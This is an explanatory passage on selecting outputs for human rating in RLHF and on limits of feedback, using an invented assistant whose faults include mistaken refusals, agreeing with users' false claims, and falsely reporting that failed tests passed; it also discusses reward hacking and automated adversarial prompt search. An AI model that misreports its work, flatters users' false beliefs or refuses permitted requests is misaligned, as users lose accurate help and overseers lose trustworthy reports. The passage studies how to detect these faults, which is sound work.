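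Held-out tests also measure only what people decide to measure, and few people would have thought to test for goblins. An easy supplement is to compare word frequencies, answer lengths and refusal rates before and after training in situations the training was not supposed to affect.

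## Choosing which outputs to rate

Most prompts in a random sample are ordinary and the policy already handles them well, so rating its outputs for them changes little. A developer who could pick out the informative cases might learn as much from far fewer ratings. Active learning aims to do this by having the learner select which cases a person should label from a large unlabelled pool. It can save nearly all the ratings or hardly any, depending on how much the developer already knows about where the faults are.

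### Finding a boundary and finding a region

Suppose the invented assistant converts drug doses correctly up to a certain size and gets every larger one wrong. The developer wants to locate this boundary to within 0.1% of dose questions. Rating the answers to about 3,700 randomly chosen dose questions is enough to be 95% sure of doing so. The estimate can be further off only if the sample includes no question from the 0.1% just below the boundary, or none from the 0.1% just above it. The chance of that is about 2 × 0.999^3,700, or 5%.

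The developer could instead collect 3,700 dose questions without rating them, sort them by size and ask a rater about the assistant's answer to the middle one. If that answer is right, the errors begin higher up, and if it is wrong, they begin lower down. Each further rating halves the remaining range, so 12 ratings find the same boundary as rating all 3,700. Placing it ten times more precisely takes 37,000 random ratings but only 16 chosen ones. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes this as a fall from about 1/ε labels to about log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error rate.

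If the assistant gets doses wrong only within a narrow range of sizes containing 0.1% of the questions, a right answer in the middle no longer shows which side the fault is on. The developer can divide the line into 1,000 equally probable ranges, any one of which might contain the fault. A right answer rules out only the range it came from, so the developer must check about 500 ranges for an even chance of finding the fault. Dasgupta proves that no way of choosing cases avoids this.

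Once a rater has found one wrong answer, binary search works again on both sides of it. Finding that first wrong answer by rating at random takes 1,000 ratings on average. Fewer than 20 more would usually locate both edges of the range to within a hundredth of its width. If the range contained 10% of the questions, finding the first wrong answer would take about ten ratings.

Choosing which cases to rate therefore lets the developer refine a boundary with few ratings, once they have an example from each side. Finding the first example takes about as many ratings as random sampling does, unless something hints at where to look. In Dasgupta's example of such a hint, a rule labels nearly all the ordinary cases alike but splits a rare second kind of case in half. Binary search on the rare kind reveals how the rule is oriented, which points to the few exceptions among the ordinary cases. This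 again takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels, although the developer may need an enormous unlabelled pool to find enough of the rare kind. For the assistant, questions about vitamin supplements might provide such a hint. If it misread the same unit in half of them, the developer would learn which unit to look for among the drug doses.

Binary search also depends on correct ratings, because one mistake sends it to the wrong half. If each rating is right 70% of the time, the chance that 12 in a row are right is 1.4%. Taking a majority vote of 25 raters at each step raises that chance to about 80% but takes 300 ratings. Ratings near a boundary may be less reliable than average, because good and bad answers are hardest to tell apart there.

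### Uncertain comparisons

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists the usual rules for choosing cases. A developer can pick cases the model is least certain about, cases several models disagree on, cases likely to change the model or reduce its errors the most, or cases that resemble many others.

A reward model can be uncertain because the existing ratings don't show which answer raters prefer, or because raters are evenly divided. Suppose a developer fits five reward models to the same ratings from different random starting points. For one pair of answers, they put the chance that a rater prefers the first at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For another pair, all five put it at 50%. The average prediction is the same, but the existing ratings leave raters' preference unclear only for the first pair. For the second, the models all predict an even split, so another rating would change their predictions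 little. Choosing pairs with predictions close to 50% will use up ratings on ties like this. Developers can avoid this by choosing pairs with high variance between the models' predictions.

A developer who knows which features matter can use a more direct rule, D-optimal design, which selects the comparisons that minimize the joint uncertainty about all the feature weights. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes several ways to adapt it to preference ratings, one of which also models the raters' expertise. In the earlier example of a reward based on tone and accuracy, only 30 of 3,000 pairs differed in accuracy. D-optimal design would instead select 1,500 pairs that differ in accuracy and 1,500 that differ in tone. This would cut the margin of error for accuracy from 0.8 to about 0.11 and raise the one for tone only slightly. But the developer can't use the rule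 to select pairs that differ in accuracy if nobody has thought of accuracy as a feature.

### Confident errors

A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to the errors it makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier whose training pictures show only black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may learn to ignore noses and whiskers. It would then confidently label a white dog as a cat. A developer who has people check only the classifier's least confident answers will miss these errors.

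A reward model can fail in the same way. If every neatly formatted dose in the rated sample was also correct, all five models in the ensemble may score a neatly formatted wrong dose highly. Their predictions agree, so uncertainty sampling does not select that output for rating.

Lakkaraju and colleagues search among the confident answers instead. Their method groups cases that have similar features and similar confidence scores, then asks a person about one case from each group. After that, it repeatedly chooses the group with the highest value of

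average payoff so far + √(2 ln N / Nᵢ),

where N is the total number of questions asked and Nᵢ is the number asked about that group. The payoff is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, less a charge for the person's time. Ignoring that charge, suppose that after 40 questions, 20 about group A have found six errors and two about group B have found none. The values are 0.30 + 0.61 for A and 0 + 1.92 for B, so the next question goes to B, because two questions are weak evidence that it contains no errors. The full method also gives less weight to old results, since each error found leaves fewer in its group.

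The researchers tested the method on three collections of text and one of cat and dog pictures. It did better than choosing cases at random, choosing the least confident ones, or choosing those least like the training data. On the pictures, it soon chose mostly white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few white cats, which had been in the training data.

The method works only if errors occur in clusters and the features can describe those clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that without such features, no learning method can do better than blind search. In three of their four tests, they created the errors by removing whole subgroups from the training data, which made clusters likely. But they also cite Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, who had earlier found such clusters in practice when they had people hunt for a model's confident errors. The method would suit the assistant's wrong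 doses (fault 2) if one of the groups consisted mainly of dose conversions.

### Topics, filters and complaints

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and takes a fixed number of ratings from each. For example, a developer might sort prompts into 100 topics and rate 30 outputs from each. If one topic makes up 0.1% of traffic and the assistant fails on a tenth of its prompts, those 30 ratings have a 96% chance of including a failure. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about three prompts on that topic and have a 26% chance of including a failure on it.

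Stratified sampling finds faults that are common within a small topic but misses those that are rare within every topic, and using broad topics can make these rare faults even harder to find. If medicine makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of 3,000 prompts contains about 60 medical ones. Taking 30 from each topic instead halves that number, and the chance of finding a wrong dose falls from 3% to 1.5%.

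A filter can pick out a much narrower group. Suppose a small classifier flags every question about a drug dose, whether or not it involves a conversion. These questions make up 0.1% of traffic, or 1,000 a day, and include all ten wrong answers. The fault rate among flagged prompts is then 1%, so a sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one wrong dose. Random sampling needs 300,000 ratings for the same chance. The filter also makes expert review practical. At three minutes per answer, a pharmacist could check 300 answers in 15 hours, while 300,000 would take 15,000 hours.

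| Share of the wrong doses that the filter flags | Fault rate among flagged prompts | Ratings for a 95% chance of finding one | Wrong doses a day outside the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 300 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5% | 600 | 5 |
| A tenth | 0.1% | 3,000 | 9 |

If the filter misses half the faults, 300 ratings of flagged outputs still have a 78% chance of finding one. The bigger problem is the five wrong doses a day that the filter misses, since finding one of those by random sampling takes about 600,000 ratings. A correction based on the flagged questions may spread to the missed ones if they differ only in wording, but perhaps not if they are in a language the filter doesn't cover. The developer can't detect the gap from the flagged prompts alone, because their fault rate would be 0.5% whether the filter had caught all of five faults or half of ten.

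A second filter based on different cues gives a rough check on the first. If raters find 60 wrong doses among the outputs the second filter flags over several weeks, and the first filter had also flagged 30 of them, then the first filter probably catches about half of all wrong doses. This estimate assumes that the two filters miss questions for unrelated reasons. If both depend on English keywords, they will tend to miss the same questions, and the estimate will be too high.

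Developers can use user complaints to choose outputs without designing a filter, but complaints mainly cover faults that users notice and dislike. Suppose users complain about 20% of mistaken refusals (fault 1), 0.1% of answers that agree with their false statements (fault 4) and 0.5% of everything else. Mistaken refusals then make up 2% of traffic but 46% of complaints, while agreement with false statements makes up 5% of traffic but only 0.6% of complaints. A developer who rated only the complaints would think agreement was a minor problem. At the 0.5% rate, ten wrong doses a day would produce about one complaint every 20 days.

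### Searching for bad outputs

The rules so far choose among existing cases. In adversarial testing, people write new prompts to provoke a bad output. Developers can also automate the search for such prompts. One language model writes prompts, the policy answers them, a judge scores how bad each answer is, and the program produces variations on the worst cases. The threshold method of Eshra and colleagues is a search of this kind.

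This approach can reach situations outside the sampling frame. Testers who give the assistant a program with two failing tests and ask for a report could see it misreport the result (fault 3) on the first day, even though the chat log contains no such case.

An automated search works best when failures come in degrees. A judge can rank answers from slightly rude to abusive, so the program can move towards abuse step by step. A dose that is wrong by a factor of a thousand may have no milder errors leading up to it, and then the search is no better than guessing. The judge also has to detect the failure; if it scores answers highly for agreeing with the user, the search will discard those answers as harmless.

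The number of failures that testers find doesn't measure how common those failures are in use. A thousand successful attacks may all be variations on one prompt that no ordinary user would write. The developer can still use them as training examples, but needs a sample of real traffic to decide how urgent the problem is.

### Correcting an estimate for the selection

Selected ratings also give a misleading picture of the traffic unless the developer corrects for the selection. Suppose people rate 300 of the day's 1,000 flagged prompts and 2,700 of the other 999,000, and find three wrong doses, all of them flagged. Three in 3,000 would imply 1,000 wrong doses a day. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each fault as one divided by its chance of selection:

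estimated faults = sum of (1 / selection probability) over the faults found.

Each flagged prompt had a 30% chance of selection, so the estimate is 3/0.3 = 10 a day, which matches the true figure. The method works because a fault with selection probability q is counted a fraction q of the time, with a weight of 1/q, so it adds exactly one to the sum on average.

The estimate is right on average, but it can vary widely from day to day. If the filter misses half the wrong doses, five a day occur among prompts that have only a 0.27% chance of being selected. On almost 99% of days, raters find none of these, and the estimate averages about five, half the true number. On the other days, each one they find adds 370 to the estimate, making it far too high.

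If the developer stops rating unflagged prompts, their selection probability is zero and no weight can correct for their absence. The estimate then averages five, no matter how many flagged prompts people rate. Always choosing the most uncertain pairs has the same defect, because pairs on which the ensemble agrees are never selected. To avoid this, the developer can give every case in the frame a minimum probability of selection. A smaller minimum leaves more ratings for the targeted cases, but makes the largest weights larger and the estimate less stable.

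The developer can put the same weights into the reward model's training loss so that the loss reflects the traffic. It may be better to leave the weights out for dangerous faults, because weighting by frequency would understate how much a wrong dose matters.

### How many ratings selection has saved

The largest reported saving in ratings comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks inside the reward model predicted the outcome of comparing each pair. The rater then compared the two answers for which those predictions varied most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied least for "Positive."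 and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. But the offline version drew every answer from the starting policy, so the tenfold reduction reflects both selection and on-policy sampling. Two other versions chose pairs at random and updated the policy, one after every 25,600 comparisons and the other after every 64. Both did much better than the offline version. The researchers report that selection brought a large further gain, though less than tenfold. The frequently updated versions also needed a small positive constant added to each training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed.

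A reward model, not people, made the choices during training and judged the final policies. It was based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on human ratings. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn that model's preferences, but it cannot reveal a fault that the model shares with the people whose ratings it learned from. The projected thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is much less certain than the tenfold one because it comes from extending two fitted curves far beyond the data.

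A pair of answers can be highly uncertain without being the most useful one for training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt and tested several rules for choosing two of the answers for a language model to compare. Its two new rules look for a large difference in quality. One draws two plausible sets of scores from the reward model ensemble, then pairs the highest-scoring answer in one set with the lowest-scoring answer in the other. The new rules did better than both random choice and pure uncertainty, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the annotations. They may also expose some of the reward model's confident errors, since the judge can prefer the answer that the model predicted would be worse.

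Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that selecting which pairs of outputs to rate gave little or no advantage over using random pairs from the same policy, and made each round take about 20 times as long. They used an online form of DPO on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. They selected the prompts where the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In the harmlessness training, random pairs lowered that model's average score on general benchmarks by about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With selection, the score hardly changed.

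Two differences help reconcile these findings. The random baseline that Oh and colleagues used already benefited from on-policy sampling, which the offline version at DeepMind lacked. They also tested only one selection rule, which did not use an ensemble. The extra computing time might be worthwhile for a developer who pays people for ratings if the rule saved enough ratings, but it didn't in these tests.

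All of this work measured general performance, such as average win rates and benchmark scores. Reaching the same performance with fewer ratings may make rare faults harder to find. A random sample of 200,000 prompts has an 86% chance of including at least one dose conversion that the assistant gets wrong, but a sample of 20,000 has only an 18% chance. Asghari and colleagues select which answers to compare but not which prompts to use, so a developer who used their method to cut the ratings by nine tenths would probably miss the fault. The researchers suggest selecting prompts as a next step.

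### The argument against uniform coverage

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that developers cannot cover every situation equally well. In his model, human and AI agents exchange messages until they nearly agree, with high probability, on the expected value of each of several objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents may start with different beliefs about how likely the states are, and revise them by Bayes' rule. Nayebi reasons that if agreement is hard even for ideal agents like these, it can only be harder for real ones.

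The result closest to the problem of ratings concerns agents with limited computing power, who learn about one another's beliefs by drawing samples. For any "sampling-tree protocol", Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν and they need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin to exchange messages. The difference can be as small as e^(−D), where D is the number of states. Ignoring constants, 10 states would then require about 22,000 samples and 20 states about 485 million.

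Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable when the state space is large and samples are finite, because the samples include too few of the rare states with high losses. He recommends concentrating oversight on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, using adversarial sampling and a separate error limit for each part.

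The needle result resembles the rule that an event of probability p takes about 1/p random draws to find. "Inevitable" overstates the proof, which shows that some tasks contain a needle this rare, but not that a particular task does or that training would lead a policy to exploit it. The bound applies in the worst case, where no structure connects the needle to other states, whereas real policies can generalize from one state to others with similar features. Because values lie between 0 and 1, a state with a probability of one in 485 million can change the average by at most that amount. Such a state matters if its harm is far out of proportion to its frequency, or if somebody deliberately seeks it out.

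Nayebi's advice to concentrate on the critical parts of the state space holds up better than his claim of inevitability. The needle bound applies to samples drawn from the whole distribution, and the dose filter avoids it by drawing from 0.1% of the traffic. The filter was possible only because someone already suspected that drug doses were a problem. The theory gives a reason to follow the advice, but developers still have to work out which parts are critical.

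### Dividing the ratings between random and targeted cases

A developer with 3,000 ratings a day could reasonably use about 1,000 for a random sample and 2,000 for targeted cases. No experiment has established the best split, but the developer can compare the benefits and drawbacks of each part.

The developer loses little by reducing the random sample from 3,000 to 1,000. The smaller sample still contains about 20 mistaken refusals a day, and the margin of error on their rate grows from 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The chance of finding a wrong dose falls from 3% to 1%, but it was already too small to rely on. The other 2,000 ratings can cover six filtered subjects a day at 300 each, with 200 left for complaints and uncertain pairs. For each subject, 300 ratings give a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of the flagged prompts. The developer could check 180 subjects a month this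 way.

Dropping the random sample entirely would do much more harm. The sample can reveal common faults that no filter was designed to catch, and it provides the Good-Turing estimate of how much traffic belongs to kinds of prompt that nobody has rated. It also gives every case in the frame a known chance of selection, which the weighted estimates require. Over a month it produces 30,000 ratings. If the policy does not change during that month and a fault never appears in those ratings, the fault's rate is probably below 0.01%. The developer should draw this sample from tool-using sessions as well as chats, and give raters the tool logs, because otherwise the misreported test results would still have no chance of selection.

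The share of rated outputs chosen at random should be larger after the release of a new model or feature, because the developer knows less about where its faults are. If a single failure could do irreversible harm, most of the effort should go to adversarial testing before release, because waiting for the failure to turn up in a random sample is unacceptable.

Targeted prompts that state a false belief should go to fact-checkers, because the usual raters would again prefer agreement.

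## When the available ratings cannot determine the right behaviour

Even if a developer carefully chooses which outputs to rate, the ratings can still fit two incompatible ideas of good behaviour. Collecting more ratings of the same kind then does not determine which idea is right. By contrast, raters will eventually find a rare fault, such as a wrong drug dose, if they examine enough prompts.

### The two-worlds argument

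Suppose that every set of ratings the developer could collect is equally probable in two possible worlds, A and B, but that the worlds call for different behaviour. Write L_A(π) for how much worse policy π does in world A than the best policy there, and L_B(π) for the same loss in world B. Since no policy suits both worlds, suppose that for every policy

L_A(π) + L_B(π) ≥ Δ.

A learner is any procedure that turns ratings into a policy, perhaps with some randomness. The ratings have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner produces each policy with the same probability in both. Averaging the inequality over those policies gives

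expected loss in A + expected loss in B ≥ Δ.

At least one of the two losses is therefore Δ/2 or more, however many ratings there are. This holds even if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the answers, and so the questions, have the same distribution in both worlds. An earlier example showed this problem on a small scale, where both answers in every pair were equally accurate and so any weight on accuracy fitted the ratings.

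Fault 4, the invented assistant's agreement with users' false statements, can involve claims that raters cannot check, such as that a certain herb shortens colds. In world A the claim is true, and 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with it. In world B it is false, but 60% of raters believe it and prefer the same answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, a policy that agrees with probability q has an expected loss of 1 − q in world A and q in world B, so Δ is 1. No learner can guarantee an expected loss below half a point, and the developer could guarantee half a point by tossing a coin. RLHF moves the policy toward the answer most raters prefer. If it starts from even odds and trains at β = 5, the policy agrees 88% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.12 points in world A and 0.88 in world B.

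In fault 3, the assistant misreports test results in tool-using sessions, while the developer rates only chats. Suppose that in world A users want the assistant to stop when a test fails, and in world B they want it to repair the program first. The chat ratings are the same in both worlds. Reporting that all tests passed when two failed is wrong in either world. The developer knows this without any ratings, but the training algorithm has only the ratings, which do not rule out false reports. Rating the sessions as well would not help if raters saw only the final message.

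The argument requires the ratings to match exactly between the two worlds. If 60% of raters preferred agreement in one world and 61% in the other, about 26,000 independent ratings would be enough to tell the two apart, with a 5% chance of error either way.

### Learning from a signal instead of the loss

Partial monitoring is the theory of learners that do not see their own losses. In each of n rounds, the learner picks an action, which together with a hidden outcome determines a loss and a signal. The learner sees only the signal, but it knows in advance the loss and signal for every pair of action and outcome. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. The minimax regret is the best possible learner's regret on the worst sequence of outcomes.

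In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) completed a proof that every such game with finitely many actions, outcomes and signals belongs to one of four classes. Their example is a spam filter, but it also works for an assistant that responds to users' claims. The assistant can agree, correct the user, or send the claim to a fact-checker. It loses one point for a wrong response and a fixed amount for each check. Only the fact-checker reveals whether the claim is true.

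| Class | Version of the game | Growth of minimax regret over n claims | Rough size for a million claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Checking is free | Zero | 0 |
| Easy | A check costs up to half a point | About √n | 1,000 |
| Hard | A check costs more than half a point | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | There is no fact-checker | Proportional to n | 500,000 |

The sizes for the easy and hard games ignore constants and logarithms.

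If checking lowers the score by 0.3 points, it is the best action when between 30% and 70% of claims are true. An assistant that is unsure whether to agree or check can therefore check, with little loss compared with agreeing.

If each check loses 0.8 points, checking is never the best action, because always giving the more common answer loses at most 0.5 points per claim on average. Each check therefore wastes at least 0.3 points. After m checks, the assistant's estimate of the share of true claims is off by about 1/√m, which could lose it about n/√m points over n claims. The total loss, roughly m + n/√m, is smallest at m = (n/2)^(2/3), or about 6,300 checks for a million claims. With the best choice of m, it grows as n^(2/3). Without a fact-checker, the assistant can only guess. If the claims are all true or all false, it gets half of them wrong, while the best single answer gets none wrong.

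*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) extends the classification of games as easy, hard or hopeless to rewards that depend on features. A game is globally observable if, for any two actions that could be best, some combination of the available signals reveals which is better. It is locally observable if the learner can find this out using actions that lose little more reward than the two it is deciding between. Easy games are locally observable, hard ones are only globally observable, and hopeless ones are neither.

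Formally, a problem is globally observable if one can assign a number to each signal so that, whatever the outcome, the numbers add up to the difference in loss between two actions. The loss from agreeing is one point lower than the loss from correcting if the claim is true, and one point higher if it is false. Assigning −1 to the fact-checker's "true" and +1 to its "false" gives exactly these differences. Without the fact-checker, the assistant gets the same signal for true and false claims, so the total would be the same in both cases and could not match both differences.

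Preference comparisons can fall into the easy, hard or hopeless class. In one game that Kirschner and colleagues describe, the learner shows two answers, sees a noisy measure of the difference in their quality, and receives a reward equal to their combined quality, which it doesn't see. The game is easy if the learner can show any pair, because comparing the two leading candidates earns at least as much reward as showing the worse one twice. It is hard if raters compare answer A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The learner can then add the two differences together, but it has to keep showing B, which may be far worse than the other two. If no chain of comparisons connects A with C, the game is hopeless. This would happen if raters compared short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones.

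### Rewards that the learner sometimes or never sees

In partial monitoring, every round starts afresh. But when an agent uses tools, its actions affect both the situations it meets later and whether anyone is there to judge those actions. A Markov decision process describes such an agent, whose action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state and a reward. A monitored Markov decision process adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor is usually assumed to be truthful, so the agent sees either the correct reward or a blank. Unseen rewards still count, so the task remains the same if a supervisor goes home for the evening.

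This model fits fault 3, in which the ratings are missing. It does not fit fault 4, in which they are present and wrong.

A common method of exploration fails when some rewards are hidden. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) give the example of a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that anything untried is valuable until it sees evidence otherwise. It takes the near coin without seeing its value, so it keeps its high estimate and takes the same coin again. It has to press the button to learn what the coins are worth, although the best policy is to fetch the large coin without pressing it. The researchers prove that an agent that deliberately returns to whatever it has tried least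 will find the best policy, provided that it can reach every state, any reward it is shown is accurate, and every reward is visible in some circumstances.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, drop the last condition. A single reward that the monitor never shows can make the problem unsolvable, meaning that no amount of exploration guarantees the best policy. To define a fallback, the researchers consider every process that matches the real one except in the rewards that the agent can never see. Each of those could lie anywhere in a known range. If different values call for different policies, the two-worlds argument applies. The agent then aims for the policy with the highest guaranteed value:

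cautious policy = the π that maximises the lowest value of π over all these processes.

The agent only has to consider the process in which every hidden reward is as low as possible. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often and how soon the policy earns it. The weights are never negative, so this process gives every policy its lowest possible value.

In their illustration, an agent has three paths. The right path leads to a snake, and the middle path leads to gold bars. The left path leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see the result of taking it. The cautious agent assumes the left path leads to a snake and takes the gold.

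In a later experiment, the researchers value the chest at 1, the gold at 0.1 and the snake at −10. By taking the gold, the cautious agent gets 10.1 points more per trip than it would by going left if the left path leads to a snake, and 0.9 points less if it leads to the chest. An agent that weighed the probabilities would go left if it were more than about 92% sure of finding the chest. The cautious agent would still take the gold at 99%, and would get 0.79 points less per trip on average than if it went left.

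In an earlier example, about 8% of the invented assistant's traffic belonged to kinds of prompt that raters had never seen. Assuming the worst about every answer to those prompts would mean declining 80,000 prompts a day. It would also mean assuming that declining is safe, but somebody who has just mixed bleach with ammonia could be harmed by a refusal. If nobody has rated refusals of those prompts either, refusing and answering have the same worst case, so caution gives no reason to prefer either.

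Caution also discourages the agent from finding out whether a reward is really invisible. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore reserve some episodes for seeking rewards that the agent has never seen. After N failed attempts, the agent's upper limit on the chance of seeing a particular reward is

1 − e^(−b/N),

where b sets the confidence level. With b = 3 and N = 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, which is the zero-failure bound for 3,000 ratings in another guise. The researchers' guarantee on how long the agent performs clearly worse than the cautious policy grows as 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward that is sometimes visible. In a simpler setting, they show that no method can do much better. An agent can never establish that ρ is zero rather than tiny, so at some point it has to stop looking without knowing.

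Their method learned the cautious policy on a small grid, even when monitoring, which carried a penalty, revealed rewards only one time in 20. The earlier method of Parisi and colleagues kept entering cells whose rewards were never visible, because it never revised its random initial guesses about them. But all of those cells had a reward of −10, so caution was bound to help. The experiment did not measure how much reward caution loses when the hidden rewards are good.

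### Extrapolating from the rewards that are visible

A less drastic response is to guess the hidden rewards from the visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one experiment, it saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network learned to predict them from the robot's observations, and the robot used those predictions everywhere.

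The robot watered plants almost as well in the right half of the room as in the left. Formally, the problem is unsolvable, because no reward shows whether plants on the right need water. The robot succeeded because its network extrapolated a simple rule, and the researchers had built a room where that rule was correct. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, since in a room where the plants on the right should stay dry, the robot would have received the same rewards on the left and wrongly watered the plants on the right.

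The researchers then put cacti in the right half, with a penalty of 1 point for watering one. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the ordinary plants there. It could tell the two apart, since its input coded an ordinary plant as (1, 1, 0) and a cactus as (0, 1, 1). But nothing it had seen connected that difference with a penalty.

To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. To train the "1-of-10" policy, they repeatedly drew ten of these models and improved the policy's score on whichever model rated it lowest. For "5-of-10", they used the average of the five lowest scores. This is milder than assuming the worst about every hidden reward, because the policy is pessimistic only where the models disagree.

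The test room had ordinary plants and cacti in both halves, so the robot could now learn about cacti. The right half also contained plants with codes the robot had never seen. One of these, (1, 0, 0), is the exact opposite of a cactus. The robot with a single reward model watered this plant about four times per episode, roughly as often as ordinary plants, though the average varied greatly between runs (95% interval 0.8 to 8). Both cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16–30% more often than before.

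This improves on refusing everything unfamiliar. But the cautious robot would also neglect an unfamiliar plant that needed water, and no reward would reveal the mistake. Like uncertainty sampling, the method misses errors that all the models share.

### Feedback biased in an unknown direction

Fault 4 involves ratings that are visible but misleading. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how many ratings a learner needs when feedback is biased in a share α of contexts. Two possible worlds, "+" and "−", reward different actions in these "hard" contexts. There, the label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in world "+" and ½ − ε in world "−". Elsewhere, labels are coin tosses. Following the wrong world's policy lowers reward by γ on average.

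Gaikwad's bound applies to any learner that asks for at most n labels. In at least one world, its expected loss is at least

(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε).

Here atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and κ is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε and one that lands heads with probability ½ − ε. The proof treats each label from a hard context as one toss, so the total divergence from n labels is at most nακ. A standard inequality implies that any test confuses the two worlds with probability at least ¼ × e^(−nακ), and each confusion results in a loss of γ.

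For fault 4, with α = 5% and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 7% of γ after 300 labels and about a millionth of γ after 3,000. Because it falls so quickly, the bound is little evidence of a lasting problem.

However, the construction appears to contain an error. The proof assumes the learner observes whether the label favours the truly better action, but the learner observes only which action the label favours. Suppose there are two actions, and in world + action 1 is better and the label favours it with probability ½ + ε. In world −, action 2 is better and the label favours it with probability ½ − ε, so the label again favours action 1 with probability ½ + ε. The label probabilities are the same in both worlds because the better action and the direction of the bias both flip, and the two changes cancel out.

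| What changes between the worlds | Label favours action 1 in world + | Label favours action 1 in world − | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better action and direction of bias | ½ + ε | ½ + ε | The loss never shrinks |
| Better action only | ½ + ε | ½ − ε | The loss can shrink as labels accumulate |
| Direction of bias only | ½ + ε | ½ − ε | The same policy is right in both worlds |

Gaikwad's general definition requires only that the rewards differ in the hard contexts. But his two-action example reverses the rewards there, and one of his later proofs relies on the best actions disagreeing throughout those contexts. This is the case in the first row of the table. The divergence is then zero, and the two-worlds argument gives a loss of at least γ/2 in one of the worlds, however large n is. The stated bound is still true but far too weak.

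It is less kind to the proposed remedy, an oracle that flags the hard contexts. Gaikwad calculates that a learner could then take a majority vote among the flagged labels and reduce the expected loss to η with about

(1/(2αε²)) × ln(γ/η)

queries. With the same α and ε, reducing the loss to 1% of γ would take about 4,600. But this assumes that the flagged labels lean in different directions in the two worlds. If their distribution is the same in both, the vote gives the same result in both. The flag reveals where the labels are biased, and the learner also has to know which way.

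The paper provides no experimental evidence on any of this. It describes a simulation and three graphs, but has only placeholders where the graphs should be.

### What can break the deadlock

To decide between two worlds, the developer needs an observation that is more likely in one than in the other. For fault 3, that means ratings from people who can read the tool's log. For the claim about the herb, the developer could ask a specialist or look for a clinical trial. Such checks may be too expensive to use all the time, but the policy can keep using what it learns from them after they stop, as with the button in the corridor.

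When nobody can judge an answer at the time, later outcomes can show whether it was right. Suppose users complain within a day in 10% of sessions where all tests passed, and in 40% of sessions where the assistant falsely reported that they had. If a fifth of the assistant's reports of success are false, users will complain after 16% of those reports, compared with 10% if all were true. The developer would need about 330 sessions to distinguish these rates with a 5% chance of error either way. This method requires knowing the normal complaint rate, and users are harmed before anyone learns of the problem. That may be acceptable when the problem is a failed test, but it makes complaints a poor way to detect dangerous drug doses.

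The remaining option is to rule out one of the worlds by assumption. If the developer knew that 80% of raters prefer agreement when a claim is true and 60% when it is false, they could use the biased ratings to judge whether a claim is true. Accepting a claim when at least 70 of 100 independent ratings favour agreement would give the wrong verdict less than 3% of the time.

Kirschner and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the learner chooses between two actions and receives no information. One action earns a point under either of two outcomes, and the other earns nothing. If the unknown quantities are the probabilities of the outcomes, the first action is always best and the game is trivial. If the model also allows these quantities to be negative, the second action could be best and the game is hopeless.

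Ratings that are equally likely in two possible worlds cannot test an assumption that rules one of them out, so the developer needs at least a few observations from cases where the right behaviour differs between the two. The choice of cases matters. A moisture sensor next to an ordinary plant in the right half of the robot's room would have supported the rule of watering everything that looks like a plant, but feedback on watering a cactus would have refuted it.
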